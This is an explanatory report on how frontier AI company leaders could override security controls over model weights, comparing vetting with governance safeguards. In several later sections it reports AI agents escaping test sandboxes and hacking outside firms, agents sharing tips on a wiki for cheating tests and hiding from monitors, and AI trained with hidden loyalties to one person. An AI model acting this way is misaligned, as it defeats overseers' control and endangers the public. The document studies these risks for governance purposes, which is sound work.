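# Executive power to override security at frontier AI companies: vetting and governance safeguards compared

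## What AI companies protect and who decides on access

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train AI models at least as capable as any in existence. Each runs a security programme to keep thieves, foreign intelligence services and disloyal staff away from its models, and a few people at the top of each company have authority over that programme. A chief executive can tell engineers to copy a model to a new site, excuse a colleague from a rule, or change the rule. An executive override is the use of this authority to set aside or weaken a security control, meaning any technical or procedural limit on who can reach, copy or change protected assets. Governments and companies can guard against harmful overrides in two broad ways. They can vet leaders by examining their background, finances, contacts and conduct to judge whether to trust them, or they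 can write governance rules that apply whoever the leader is.

### Model weights

The model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers called the model weights. During training, a program adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. To answer a question, a computer turns the question into numbers and runs them through the weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable computers can run the model if they also know its architecture, the plan of how the numbers connect. An engineer can memorize the architecture, and a thief may be able to infer it from the weights.

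*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, explains that the weights file is the natural target for theft because a thief can run the model without paying to train it. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

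Theft of weights is also permanent. Copying leaves the original in place, so the company may not notice, and it has no control over the copy afterwards. Other security failures can be easier to contain. In April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key for sending requests to its models. The key gave access to, among others, Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, running without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip because the model was still on its own servers, which would not have been possible if the contractors had taken the weights. The holder of a stolen copy can also remove its safety behaviour with a little further training,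 as Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably two, citing a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024.

Some companies publish weights deliberately. For the outside world the result is the same as a leak because nobody can withdraw the file, so RAND's researchers see no value in guarding copies of a published model. A transfer of weights out of the company can therefore be a theft or a business decision, depending on who ordered it and whether that person had the right to.

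### Code, know-how and models the public never sees

Weights are the easiest of the important assets to secure because they sit in one file. Algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make training cheaper or models better, are harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, examines them. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. Such insights are found in training code, documents and chat messages, and in the heads of researchers and executives, and they can leak through a conversation. The main remedy on offer is compartmentalisation, which means splitting up knowledge so that few people hold all of it. This is awkward to apply to a chief executive, whose job requires a view of the whole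 company.

OpenAI has protected its code and its weights very differently. According to *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report syndicated by NDTV, the company stored most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps its weights and much of its most sensitive work elsewhere, under strict access controls.

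Companies also hold models that outsiders cannot use. Anthropic staff had an early version of Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. Delaney and colleagues point to "helpful-only" versions, which companies keep for testing and research without the public product's safety filters. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, adds models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave in order to study the behaviour, and versions with extra skill at tasks such as hacking. A thief could do more harm with some of these than with the released model. Small internal variants may also never go through the full evaluations that trigger stricter security.

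### The RAND security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels according to which attackers a system can probably stop. Security Level 1 (SL1) stops amateurs, and SL2 stops low-effort, opportunistic attacks by professional hackers. SL3 stops organised cybercrime and insiders such as disgruntled employees. SL4 stops most routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies, and SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Each level includes all the measures of the one below. RAND presents the levels as a benchmark for security teams, not a certification, and in 2024 judged that SL5 was not yet achievable.

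*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3 today. It says Anthropic has taken some steps towards SL4, such as allowing only listed programs to run and limiting outgoing data, though it enforces those limits in the network and not yet in hardware, as SL4 requires. This is an unaudited outside estimate, and it looks generous for the companies as a whole. NDTV reported that in July 2026 three researchers at a small security firm used a rival's AI model to break into OpenAI employees' accounts and reached some internal systems, including the main code repository. RAND's levels concern model weights, so a code breach doesn't settle whether the estimate is too high, but a company at SL3 should be able to hold off criminal groups with far more resources than three people.

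Anthropic has its own scale, AI Safety Levels (ASL), whose numbers don't match those of RAND's security levels (SL). *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an essay on company safety claims, likens ASL-4 to RAND's SL5. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the threats ASL-3 covers and says that defending against them takes more investment than it has made so far.

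### The usual protections

Companies draw on much the same set of protections for weights:

- Restricted access: only named people can use the weights, preferably through software that does not let them copy the file.
- Approval by several people: a sensitive action goes ahead only when at least two authorised people agree to it.
- Limits on outgoing data: the network caps how fast anything can leave the servers that hold the weights.
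- Logging: the system records who touched the weights and when, and software flags unusual patterns.
- Staff screening: the company checks people's backgrounds before hiring and watches for warning signs afterwards.

Anthropic says its ASL-3 measures, which include two-party authorisation and caps on outgoing data, are meant to protect against "non-state threat actors". Some of RAND's experts thought model weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access is cut to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

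The cap on outgoing data works because the file is so big. Sending two terabytes takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but about six months at one megabit per second, which gives the security team time to notice. But somebody in the company has the authority to raise the cap.

### Who decides

Formal authority in a company runs downward from its owners. The description that follows is the normal pattern, and individual companies depart from it.

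A controlling shareholder, who has enough votes to choose or remove the board, seldom takes part in security decisions but influences them through appointments and sometimes through deals. RAND's list of ways to steal model weights includes an investor gaining financial leverage over a company, then promoting a partnership that gives the partner legitimate access.

The board of directors appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves the largest transactions and decides how much risk the company will accept. It can reserve some decisions for itself, such as changes to safety policy. But it meets only occasionally, and most of what it knows about security comes from the executives it supervises. Staff sometimes bypass those executives. NDTV reported that Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, shared a memo on Chinese infiltration with some board members in 2023, after an outsider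 had broken into the company's internal messaging system.

The chief executive runs the company on the board's behalf and, with the other senior executives, sets budgets and release dates and settles disputes over whether to release or wait. These decisions affect security even when nobody changes a security rule. OpenAI executives told employees who had raised security concerns that testing had to go as fast as possible to keep the release on time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives can also use this power to strengthen security. One of NDTV's sources said that in August 2026 the executive in charge of product development at OpenAI moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto its security infrastructure. An executive with the power to make such a move can usually reverse it.

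The security officer, usually called the chief information security officer (CISO), writes the detailed rules, runs the security team, decides on access and exceptions, and investigates incidents. In many companies the officer reports to the chief executive or another executive, who can overrule the officer's decisions and controls the officer's budget.

Engineers carry out the decisions. They hold the credentials, configure the permissions and start the copying job, so an engineer with administrator rights may be technically able to move the weights without being entitled to. A chief executive may have no credentials for the servers and not know how to use them, yet be entitled to order an engineer to move the weights. The chief executive can often also change the rule under which the engineer would have refused.

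### Protections that face outward and downward

Most of what companies have published about securing model weights deals with people who lack permission to access them. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the safety policies of twelve companies and described their common element on weights as measures to prevent access by "unauthorized actors". Anthropic's (2026) proposal for legislation likewise counts the "unauthorized exfiltration" of weights as a critical safety incident. But a transfer ordered by the chief executive may be authorised, depending on the company's internal rules, which the chief executive may be able to change.

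Public documents reveal little about who holds that power. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used methods from aviation and nuclear safety to reconstruct the control structure of a typical frontier company from published safety frameworks, other company documents and legislation. They could identify what enforces the access rules but not who writes them. Without a known author, they saw no check on the rules drifting slowly, since code review looks at one change at a time. They acknowledge that someone inside each company may well be responsible for the rules. They were studying the risk of AI systems escaping human control, but the same rules also govern people. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of AI companies by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, also found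 that the frameworks sometimes lack "clear decision authority".

RAND is the exception in treating a company's own leaders as a serious source of risk. Its list of attacks includes access that some or all of the executive leaders have knowingly approved, for instance because someone has paid the company for it. The evidence for this risk is thin, because the only example is an FBI wiretapping tool that operated under court authorisation, which is a different case from a rogue chief executive. Still, two of RAND's measures apply directly to leaders: vetting investors and others in "positions of influence", and giving the security team the power to refuse to compromise security for other stakeholders. Both first appear at SL4, a level above where *Closing the AI Security Gap* places the industry.

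The protections in use were thus designed mainly to guard against outsiders and employees, and the people at the top can change them. Two possible safeguards are vetting those people and limiting what any of them can do alone. Vetting may keep a compromised or reckless person out of the job, but it does not stop a leader with a clean record who later overrides a rule because they think it is making the company lose its lead. A second approver, a security officer who can go directly to the board, or a log read by someone outside management can catch that decision, provided the leader cannot remove the safeguard first.

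## What counts as an executive override of security

Three powers affect what happens to a company's model weights, and different people can hold them. Access is the ability to reach the weights, through server credentials or entry to the building that houses the servers. Authority is the right to tell someone with access what to do. Control of the rules is the power to change the security policy or choose the people who apply it.

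Engineers often have access but little authority, while chief executives tend to have much authority but little access. Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco, had legitimate administrator rights over the city's fibre-optic network and used them to deny the city control of parts of it. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) includes this among the famous insider cases.

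Most security measures restrict access. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that in August 2026, after its models had hacked into outside systems during tests, Anthropic said it was reducing the number of human and automated accounts that can access its weights. Having fewer accounts helps against a stolen password or a dishonest engineer but does little against a chief executive, who can still give orders to whoever keeps an account.

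### Four forms of override

No company can fix every weakness it knows about, so companies routinely accept risks. In ordinary risk acceptance, the person responsible for a risk decides to live with it, records why, and usually sets an end date and some substitute protection. In an override, a leader uses their authority to get past a control that should have limited their decision. An override may still be right. For example, if fire threatens a data centre, a chief executive might reasonably order engineers to copy the weights elsewhere without waiting for a second approval.

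The simplest override is a leader's direct order to do something the rules forbid, or to act before the required approvals are given. The order breaks a rule that remains in force. Telling an engineer to copy the model weights to a new site is an ordinary instruction if the required approvals come first.

A leader who makes an exception keeps the rule for everybody else and excuses one person, device or transfer. Security teams grant exceptions routinely. An exception is ordinary risk acceptance when somebody other than the beneficiary grants it, for a stated reason and period, and records it. It is an override when leaders excuse themselves, overrule a security officer who has refused, or keep the exception off the record. Some companies disclose limited information about exceptions to outsiders. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current edition of its main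 safety policy, the company commits to disclosing noteworthy departures from the protections it has described, even temporary ones. It says it will generally do so in its next Risk Report, a document it publishes every three to six months.

A policy change weakens the rule itself, so the same act then complies and an auditor who checks conduct against the rules finds nothing wrong. Rules do need revising, and often someone notices this by breaking one. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of model tests three days after its own three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months because, it said, the shorter one led to rushed and poorer tests. Anthropic (2026) reports both the lapse and the change on its page of policy updates, so outsiders can judge whether the reason was good. A revision is an override when a leader makes it to allow a particular act that the old rule was blocking.

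Finally, the leader can remove the person who objects, by dismissing them, moving them to other work or giving their approval role to someone more willing. The rules stay the same, and the next approval looks valid. Leaders also replace security staff for poor work or in a reorganisation, so outsiders can seldom tell why someone was replaced. The best clue is whether the new official soon approves a request that the old one refused.

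A leader whose order is refused can try other forms of override, up to replacing the security officer. A safeguard that stops only direct orders is therefore weak.

### Whether a chief executive fits the definition of an insider risk

The US government's definition of an insider threat comes from the National Insider Threat Task Force, which guides federal agencies on the subject. It covers anyone given access who then damages American security by using it, "wittingly or unwittingly". Examples include espionage, unauthorised disclosure of national security information and the loss of government resources. Pistillo and colleagues, who quote the definition to argue that governments should treat AI models as possible insiders, reduce it to authorised access and acts that can damage national security. The definition doesn't require malice, so it includes harm caused by carelessness or by someone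 who believes they are in the right.

A chief executive without credentials can still meet the access test, because access is usually understood to cover personnel and facilities as well as networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a US agency that advises companies on protection, also counts a "special understanding" of an organisation. A chief executive has access to the staff who can access the weights, and knows better than almost anyone how the company works.

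The result of the harm test is less obvious because the test concerns harm to the United States, not to the insider's employer. A chief executive who sent weights to a hostile country could meet the test even if doing so made the company richer.

The term "unauthorised disclosure" fits AI companies badly. The head of a defence contractor can leak a classified document because the government decides who may see it. An AI company normally decides who may access its own model weights, and the chief executive acts on its behalf, so a disclosure the chief executive approves may not be unauthorised.

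### The argument that a leader's order cannot be a breach

Much of the time, a chief executive's order that weakens security is not a breach. For example, a chief executive may let staff work from home on less secure networks, which makes the company easier to attack. Some would conclude that a chief executive's order is never a breach. They would argue that a breach is an act without permission, and that the board has appointed the chief executive to give permission on the company's behalf. The company owns the weights and makes its own security rules, and whoever may make a rule may normally waive it. On this view, an engineer who copies the weights on the chief executive's order is doing what the company wants, and anyone who calls it a breach simply dislikes a business decision.

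The chief executive's authority has limits, because the board delegates it and can keep some decisions for itself. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the safety policy, propose changes to that policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body. If the chief executive ordered something the policy forbids without first getting the policy changed, the order would break the company's own rule. Officers also owe the company a duty of loyalty, so giving an order in return for a bribe breaches that duty even if giving such orders is part of the job.

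Laws limit the company as a whole. Export controls can forbid sending certain technology abroad regardless of who approves it, and California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. An unlawful order may well be the company's decision, but it puts the company in breach of the law. Public commitments limit the company in a similar way, because customers, staff and governments plan around them.

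These limits have large gaps. Leaders owe loyalty to the company, so this duty does not rule out an order that earns the company money and endangers everyone else, and American courts rarely second-guess business decisions made in good faith. Laws can hold a company to a document it wrote. Anthropic, for example, deals with SB 53 in a compliance framework separate from its main policy. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin objects that this framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to Calvin's wider criticism by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, including its support for SB 53, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

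Public commitments are the easiest to undo. Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to keeping the risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy ended that commitment, on the grounds that if one careful company stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), says this broke promises on which many people had based important decisions. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, thinks it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company would not follow in practice (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 2026). The commitment bound Anthropic's leaders only until they and the board decided to change it.

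So the argument is wrong when a chief executive acts alone against the board's rules or the law, but largely right when the decision is lawful and the board supports it. In that case, only someone outside the company can object effectively, and it is more useful to ask who could be harmed than whether anyone disobeyed the company.

### Six cases

A chief executive might have a model's weights copied to a data centre abroad to give a large customer there faster service. This is ordinary business if the security team has already checked the site and the contract, but it is an override by direct order if the chief executive orders the copy before that review. Anthropic, for example, has its responsible scaling officer review major contracts for consistency with its safety policy. The company gets the revenue, but the host government or local staff get a chance to take the weights. This insider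 risk falls mainly on the home country and the public, though the company could also lose its most valuable asset.

**A leader exempted from device rules.** A chief executive dislikes the company's locked-down phone and uses a personal one. As part of its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic planned to let only approved software run on every staff device. Exempting one device undoes much of this protection if it belongs to the person whose messages a spy would most like to read. The leader means no harm, but the definition covers unwitting harm, and this is an insider risk to the company itself. It is probably the most common of the six cases and the easiest for a security officer to let pass.

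A board overrides security by policy change when it properly votes to lower the security standard, for example by deciding that the company will no longer try to stop state hackers. The directors are entitled to do this. Because the company has knowingly chosen it, the decision is not usefully described as an insider risk to the company, but it can be a serious risk to the public and the government. A later section covers outside checks on boards. If a director voted for the change because a foreign state was paying them, the vote is an insider risk and the company is a victim too.

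An executive may override security under threat, for example if someone kidnaps the chief executive's child and demands the model weights. The order to release them would be genuine, would come from someone with the authority to give it, and might even follow procedure. The chief executive would be both a victim and an insider risk to the company and everyone else. Vetting would probably have found nothing, because the threat did not exist at the time.

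**An order faked by an impostor.** A caller imitates the chief executive's voice and tells an engineer to move the weights. This is not an override, because no leader has used any authority. The attacker is an outsider, and the engineer who obeys is an unwitting insider. The trick works only where the chief executive's word is enough to move weights, so a habit of accepting real overrides makes fake ones easier. Calling the chief executive back would expose the impostor, but it would not expose the threat in the previous case, because a frightened parent would confirm the order.

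A company may release a model's weights for anyone to download, as Meta has often done. If the people entitled to make that decision follow the company's process, they set no control aside, so the release is neither an override nor an insider risk to the company. A government may still think the release harms its security, but that is a question for law. The release is an override if the chief executive publishes a model that the company's safety rules required it to keep closed.

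### Anthropic's basic and sophisticated insiders

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, listed the attackers its ASL-3 security standard covered, including criminal hackers, corporate espionage teams and internal employees. A footnote defined basic insiders as those with no permanent or temporary access to systems that process model weights, and sophisticated insiders as those who have permanent access or can request temporary access. Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders but excluded sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. Previously, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

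Anthropic required ASL-3 for models that could help people with basic technical training make weapons, such as biological ones. It explained the change by saying that the danger was large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that they were more likely to do so through a jailbreak (a trick that makes a model ignore its safeguards) than through theft. It therefore concluded that the few employees able to steal the weights added little risk. This underrates the harm one thief could do, since posting a single stolen copy online would also give many people an unguarded model.

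It is unclear which category a chief executive would fall into, because both depend on access rather than authority. A chief executive who has no access to those systems and cannot request it is a basic insider, so the promised controls should work against them. One who can request access is a sophisticated insider and out of scope. The distinction may make little difference in practice, because a chief executive without access would give the order to an engineer who has it, and that engineer is a sophisticated insider. The controls Anthropic had planned for ASL-3 would still slow the order, because they included approval by several people and a written justification for temporary access. But they would stop it only if the approvers felt free to refuse their chief executive.

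In version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic also said it would resolve unintentional ambiguities by acting on the judgement of the chief executive or the responsible scaling officer.

### The dispute over cloud providers

The public argument about these categories concerned leaders at other companies. Anthropic runs its models in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, posted on LessWrong, the online forum he runs, Oliver Habryka (2025) argued that this put Anthropic in breach of its own policy. In the threat he describes, a senior executive at one of these firms orders its corporate espionage team to take the weights. The team would alter the access logs or redirect a new copy of the model to a machine it controls, then use its physical access to extract the weights from memory. Anthropic's list of attackers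 to stop included corporate espionage teams, and Habryka took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy CISO, replied that the company applies its ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. When Habryka asked whether that held against an order from a provider's top executives, Clinton, by Habryka's account, pointed to the May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was out of scope. He cited CISA's definition to support a broader reading of "insider" that includes anyone with authorised access. He also doubted that the cloud companies had teams to steal from their partners or that executives would approve such theft. His main concern at this level of AI capability was terrorists acting alone or in small groups.

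Habryka answered that, on Karnofsky's reading, some 2,000 to 3,000 people would count as sophisticated insiders, while readers of the policy would expect 50 to 100. Karnofsky thought far fewer people at the partners had authorised access. He later said he had been thinking of people authorised to access the weights themselves and was not sure why the policy referred to systems that process them. He thought partner staff with physical access but no authorisation were still in scope, and he believed Anthropic was well protected against them. He said Anthropic would still treat a theft by someone out of scope as a security incident. Another commenter pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that no employee, however senior, can access customer data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in the design. Habryka replied that a skilled team with unlimited physical access could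 probably still extract the weights.

Habryka has the better case on the wording, because the footnote that defines the two groups is attached to the words "internal employees". The two sides were closer on the likelihood of such a theft than the argument suggests, since Habryka himself estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three firms would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. The technical question remains open because the public cannot inspect the providers' security. The scenario is itself an override, by an executive who has authority over the machines but not the weights stored on them.

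### What the current policy says about chief executives

Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise the point. Anthropic instead dropped the definitions. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, has no categories of insider, and the 2025 exclusion appears only in its list of past changes. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections but does not say whether the exclusion still applies.

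The new version does mention the chief executive as a possible threat. Once AI systems can replace a company's entire research staff at competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress, Anthropic recommends that the developer show that even "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" would gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require controls that stop staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around internal rules on how they may use the models. That is a narrower aim than stopping an order to move the weights. The passage is a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations on its own.

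The company itself plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work, use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, human or AI, and describe its progress in its Risk Reports. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer make the final decision on whether a Risk Report is adequate, but the board and the Trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead rests largely on the risks that other developers already pose.

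## Why leaders override security and what has happened when they did

Leaders who override security may be in a hurry, working for a foreign state, under threat, deceived, or seeking power for themselves. An order to copy model weights to an unreviewed data centre could have any of these causes, and the engineer who receives it usually can't tell which. The cause matters when choosing a safeguard, because vetting can detect hidden foreign payments more easily than it can detect impatience.

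The public evidence is uneven. Reporters have described haste in detail, though mostly at OpenAI. Recent prosecutions over foreign spying at AI companies involve employees, not leaders. Concern that AI leaders could be coerced or deceived rests largely on inference, and concern that they could seek personal power rests on arguments about future AI systems.

### Commercial haste

A leader in a hurry might order staff to start testing a model before the security review is finished, excuse a team from a slow approval process, or postpone security fixes until after a launch. The leader may do so in good faith, believing that if the company falls behind, less careful rivals will lead the field.

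OpenAI and Anthropic are both under this pressure. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* describes them racing to build more capable models while preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed confidentially for its offering in June 2026, and OpenAI announced its own filing less than two weeks later. The offerings could value the companies in the trillions of dollars. Rivalry also influences smaller decisions. OpenAI set an internal model to work on a famous unsolved mathematics problem after seeing online rumours that Anthropic had already solved one.

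OpenAI is the best-documented case of haste. According to The Straits Times, its executives answered security concerns by insisting on speed. A later Reuters investigation, syndicated by NDTV, traced such concerns back to before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Five unnamed people said that staff had raised them with top leaders and the board. Some of those staff concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. They believed the company's controls were so lax that a foreign government could learn about its technology with relative ease.

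Three people said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes (isolated environments) where researchers test new models. They said employees often modified these tools for their own work, and the company did not always check the changes for security problems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) got out of a supposedly sealed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Reuters did not report that a missing review caused the escape.

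OpenAI replied that it is one of the world's most targeted organisations and invests heavily in security. It said its recent actions showed that its security programme was working, and pointed to its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, who joined in October 2024. It also said it now reviews its internal tools regularly. After Reuters asked for comment, the company announced plans for its "next internal security sprint".

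The sources are unnamed, so readers can't judge how much these people saw or whether they hold a grudge. Security staff in most companies think management should listen to them more. But several people gave similar accounts, and OpenAI's statement that it now reviews its tools fits what they said about the past.

They mostly describe underinvestment, which is different from an override. If OpenAI had no rule requiring reviews of its sandboxes, its leaders did not override anything by skipping them. Likewise, insisting on speed when staff object is an override only if the company's rules required someone to resolve the objection first.

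Two former OpenAI employees have criticised the company under their own names. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". David Robinson, who spent three and a half years there, helped draft its main safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he objected to the company's practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerge. He wanted precautions more like those in nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

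Robinson's complaint suggests that leaders can rush a release without overriding security if company policy is to release first and repair later.

In September 2026, according to Hindustan Times, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who lead four of the largest AI companies, each agreed that development needed to slow. Some sceptics suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic had financial reasons to delay going public. Max Tegmark, who campaigns on AI safety, was more charitable, describing "well-meaning business leaders who are trapped in this race to the bottom". If he is right, replacing a chief executive with another of equally good character would change little, because the successor would face the same rivals and investors.

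### What happened to the warnings at OpenAI

The most famous warning was Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo to board members, titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". A break-in to OpenAI's messaging system prompted the memo. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI told its employees about the break-in in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. The hacker was not thought to have links to a foreign government.

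Reuters later reported that the hacker took details of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only messaging channels open to the whole company. If both accounts are right, every employee could read details of the company's most valuable technology, which supports Aschenbrenner's complaint.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in spring 2024 and denied that the memo he had written as a warning was the reason. The public can't tell whether OpenAI punished him for it. Watching what a replacement approves doesn't help, because Aschenbrenner had not been withholding an approval.

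Another dispute concerned an incident that OpenAI kept quiet. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents used a little-visited programming site as a message board for roughly two months. They made more than 15,000 edits, sharing tips on cheating in tests, hacking and hiding from human monitors. Their activity stopped abruptly after people or organisations linked to OpenAI web addresses visited the site. The independent researchers who investigated took this as a sign that the company had found out and shut the agents down.

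OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured staff, but as Nolan reports it, the denial does not cover the executives the employees had accused. The company also said that the incident resembled others it had already disclosed, that the industry had no standard for reporting such events, and that it would publish its own framework.

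An instruction to keep quiet weakens the other checks on leaders, though it isn't itself an override because it doesn't change who can access or copy the weights. Directors and legislators can't ask about an incident they don't know about, and an engineer who has seen colleagues pressured to keep quiet may be less willing to refuse an improper order.

### Recruitment by a foreign state

A leader working for a foreign state would rarely need to steal anything. They could sign a partnership that gives a foreign firm access to the model weights, choose a data centre in a country that suits that state, or excuse a new hire from the usual screening. Each decision would have a business reason and would break no rules if the company allowed the leader to make it.

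There is good evidence that states want AI companies' secrets. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential AI information on behalf of China. In October, American agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national and OpenAI engineer. Prosecutors charged him with planting an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper in an executive conference room. According to NDTV's account of the court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to find out about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Prosecutors have yet to prove the charge, and his lawyers did not respond to Reuters.

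Neither man could have ordered the company to relax its rules. But if the allegations against Alfozan are true, someone was interested in the executives as well as the technology. He kept in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to hire him for a new AI business in the kingdom. Such an offer is harder to recognise than a bribe, and a foreign state could make a much larger one to a chief executive, in the form of investment, computing power or access to a market. The executive might accept in good faith and only later find out what the state expected in return.

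A chief executive may be less likely to be recruited than an engineer. The leaders of these companies are mostly rich, so money alone tempts them less, and they have more to lose. But seniority doesn't rule out recruitment, as with the defence-contractor manager who sold secrets. A compromised leader could also do more harm than a compromised engineer, because a leader can make the transfer of secrets look legitimate and keep it going for years.

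### Coercion

A leader under threat might order the weights released, grant an outsider an account or call off an investigation. The threat could be violence, blackmail or arrest while travelling. It could also be aimed at the company, for instance if a government threatened to detain local staff or close a data centre. A mandatory delay could thwart a kidnapper, who needs one quick order, but a blackmailer can wait and ask for a series of small exceptions.

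No case of a frontier AI leader overriding security under threat has become public, but that is weak evidence that it has never happened. The victim would want to protect their family or reputation, and the company would want to protect its reputation. The 2023 break-in at OpenAI stayed out of the news for more than a year, even though the company had told its whole staff. A threat known to only one person would be much easier to hide.

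The information in the Alfozan case could also help someone coerce a leader. Private conversations in an executive conference room could supply material for blackmail, and a coercer could use a list of executives' trips to learn when a leader would be within reach of a particular government. Nothing in the reported charges suggests that anybody planned to use the information this way. Still, a company that restricts access to its weights but lets any engineer look up its leaders' travel could lose the weights through a coerced leader.

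### Deception

A deceived leader gives a harmful order believing it is safe. They might approve a contractor that is a front for someone else, exempt an account from security checks because they think it belongs to a colleague, or allow a risky test because they were told the test environment is sealed.

The 2026 incidents involved that last sort of false belief, though apparently no lies. Anthropic and Irregular, a company that tests its models, accidentally left test systems connected to the internet, and Claude models then attacked outside companies. Before discovering this, Anthropic's researchers thought the Hugging Face attack proved their own approach safer. OpenAI's test systems were also supposed to be closed off. Anyone at either company who approved these tests believing the systems were sealed accepted a much larger risk than they knew.

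Leaders are easy to mislead because they work from summaries. A manager whose bonus depends on a launch date can leave a security concern out of a report, and the chief executive may waive a control that the full report would have justified keeping.

AI systems may become another source of misleading reports. The agents on the German wiki exchanged advice on hiding their behaviour, and when moderators began deleting pages, one agent posted a workaround where the others could find it. OpenAI's tests of Astra, a newer model, found that its written reasoning reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's did. Hiding conduct from monitors is still far from persuading an executive to make a decision. But a leader who asks an AI assistant whether it's safe to switch off a monitor has to trust the answer or check it, and checking may need the staff whose objections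 the leader wants to override.

Vetting offers little protection when an honest leader acts on bad information. Calling the leader back to confirm the order doesn't help either, because the leader does want it carried out. Someone who gets their information from a different source has to check the order.

### Personal power

A leader seeking power might order engineers to set up a private copy of the company's best model without safety filters or logs, switch off the systems that monitor training, or train future models to favour the leader's interests. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, recommends that AI developers build security that is "robust against senior executives", to stop anyone from secretly making a model loyal to themselves and to prevent unauthorised use of versions without guardrails.

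Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, who limit the dictator's power because they can refuse orders. Sufficiently capable AI could do their jobs, and its developers could train it to obey one person. The leaders of an AI company are best placed to arrange this because they control how its systems learn. If the company's engineers were already AI systems, the chief executive could tell them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which could pass it on to the one after without anyone else knowing. Such systems might eventually run weapons or government departments.

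The same reasoning applies to overrides inside a company. Today, a chief executive who wants the model weights moved needs an engineer to move them, and the engineer can refuse, delay or tell someone. With an obedient AI workforce, the chief executive could have the weights moved without involving an engineer who might object.

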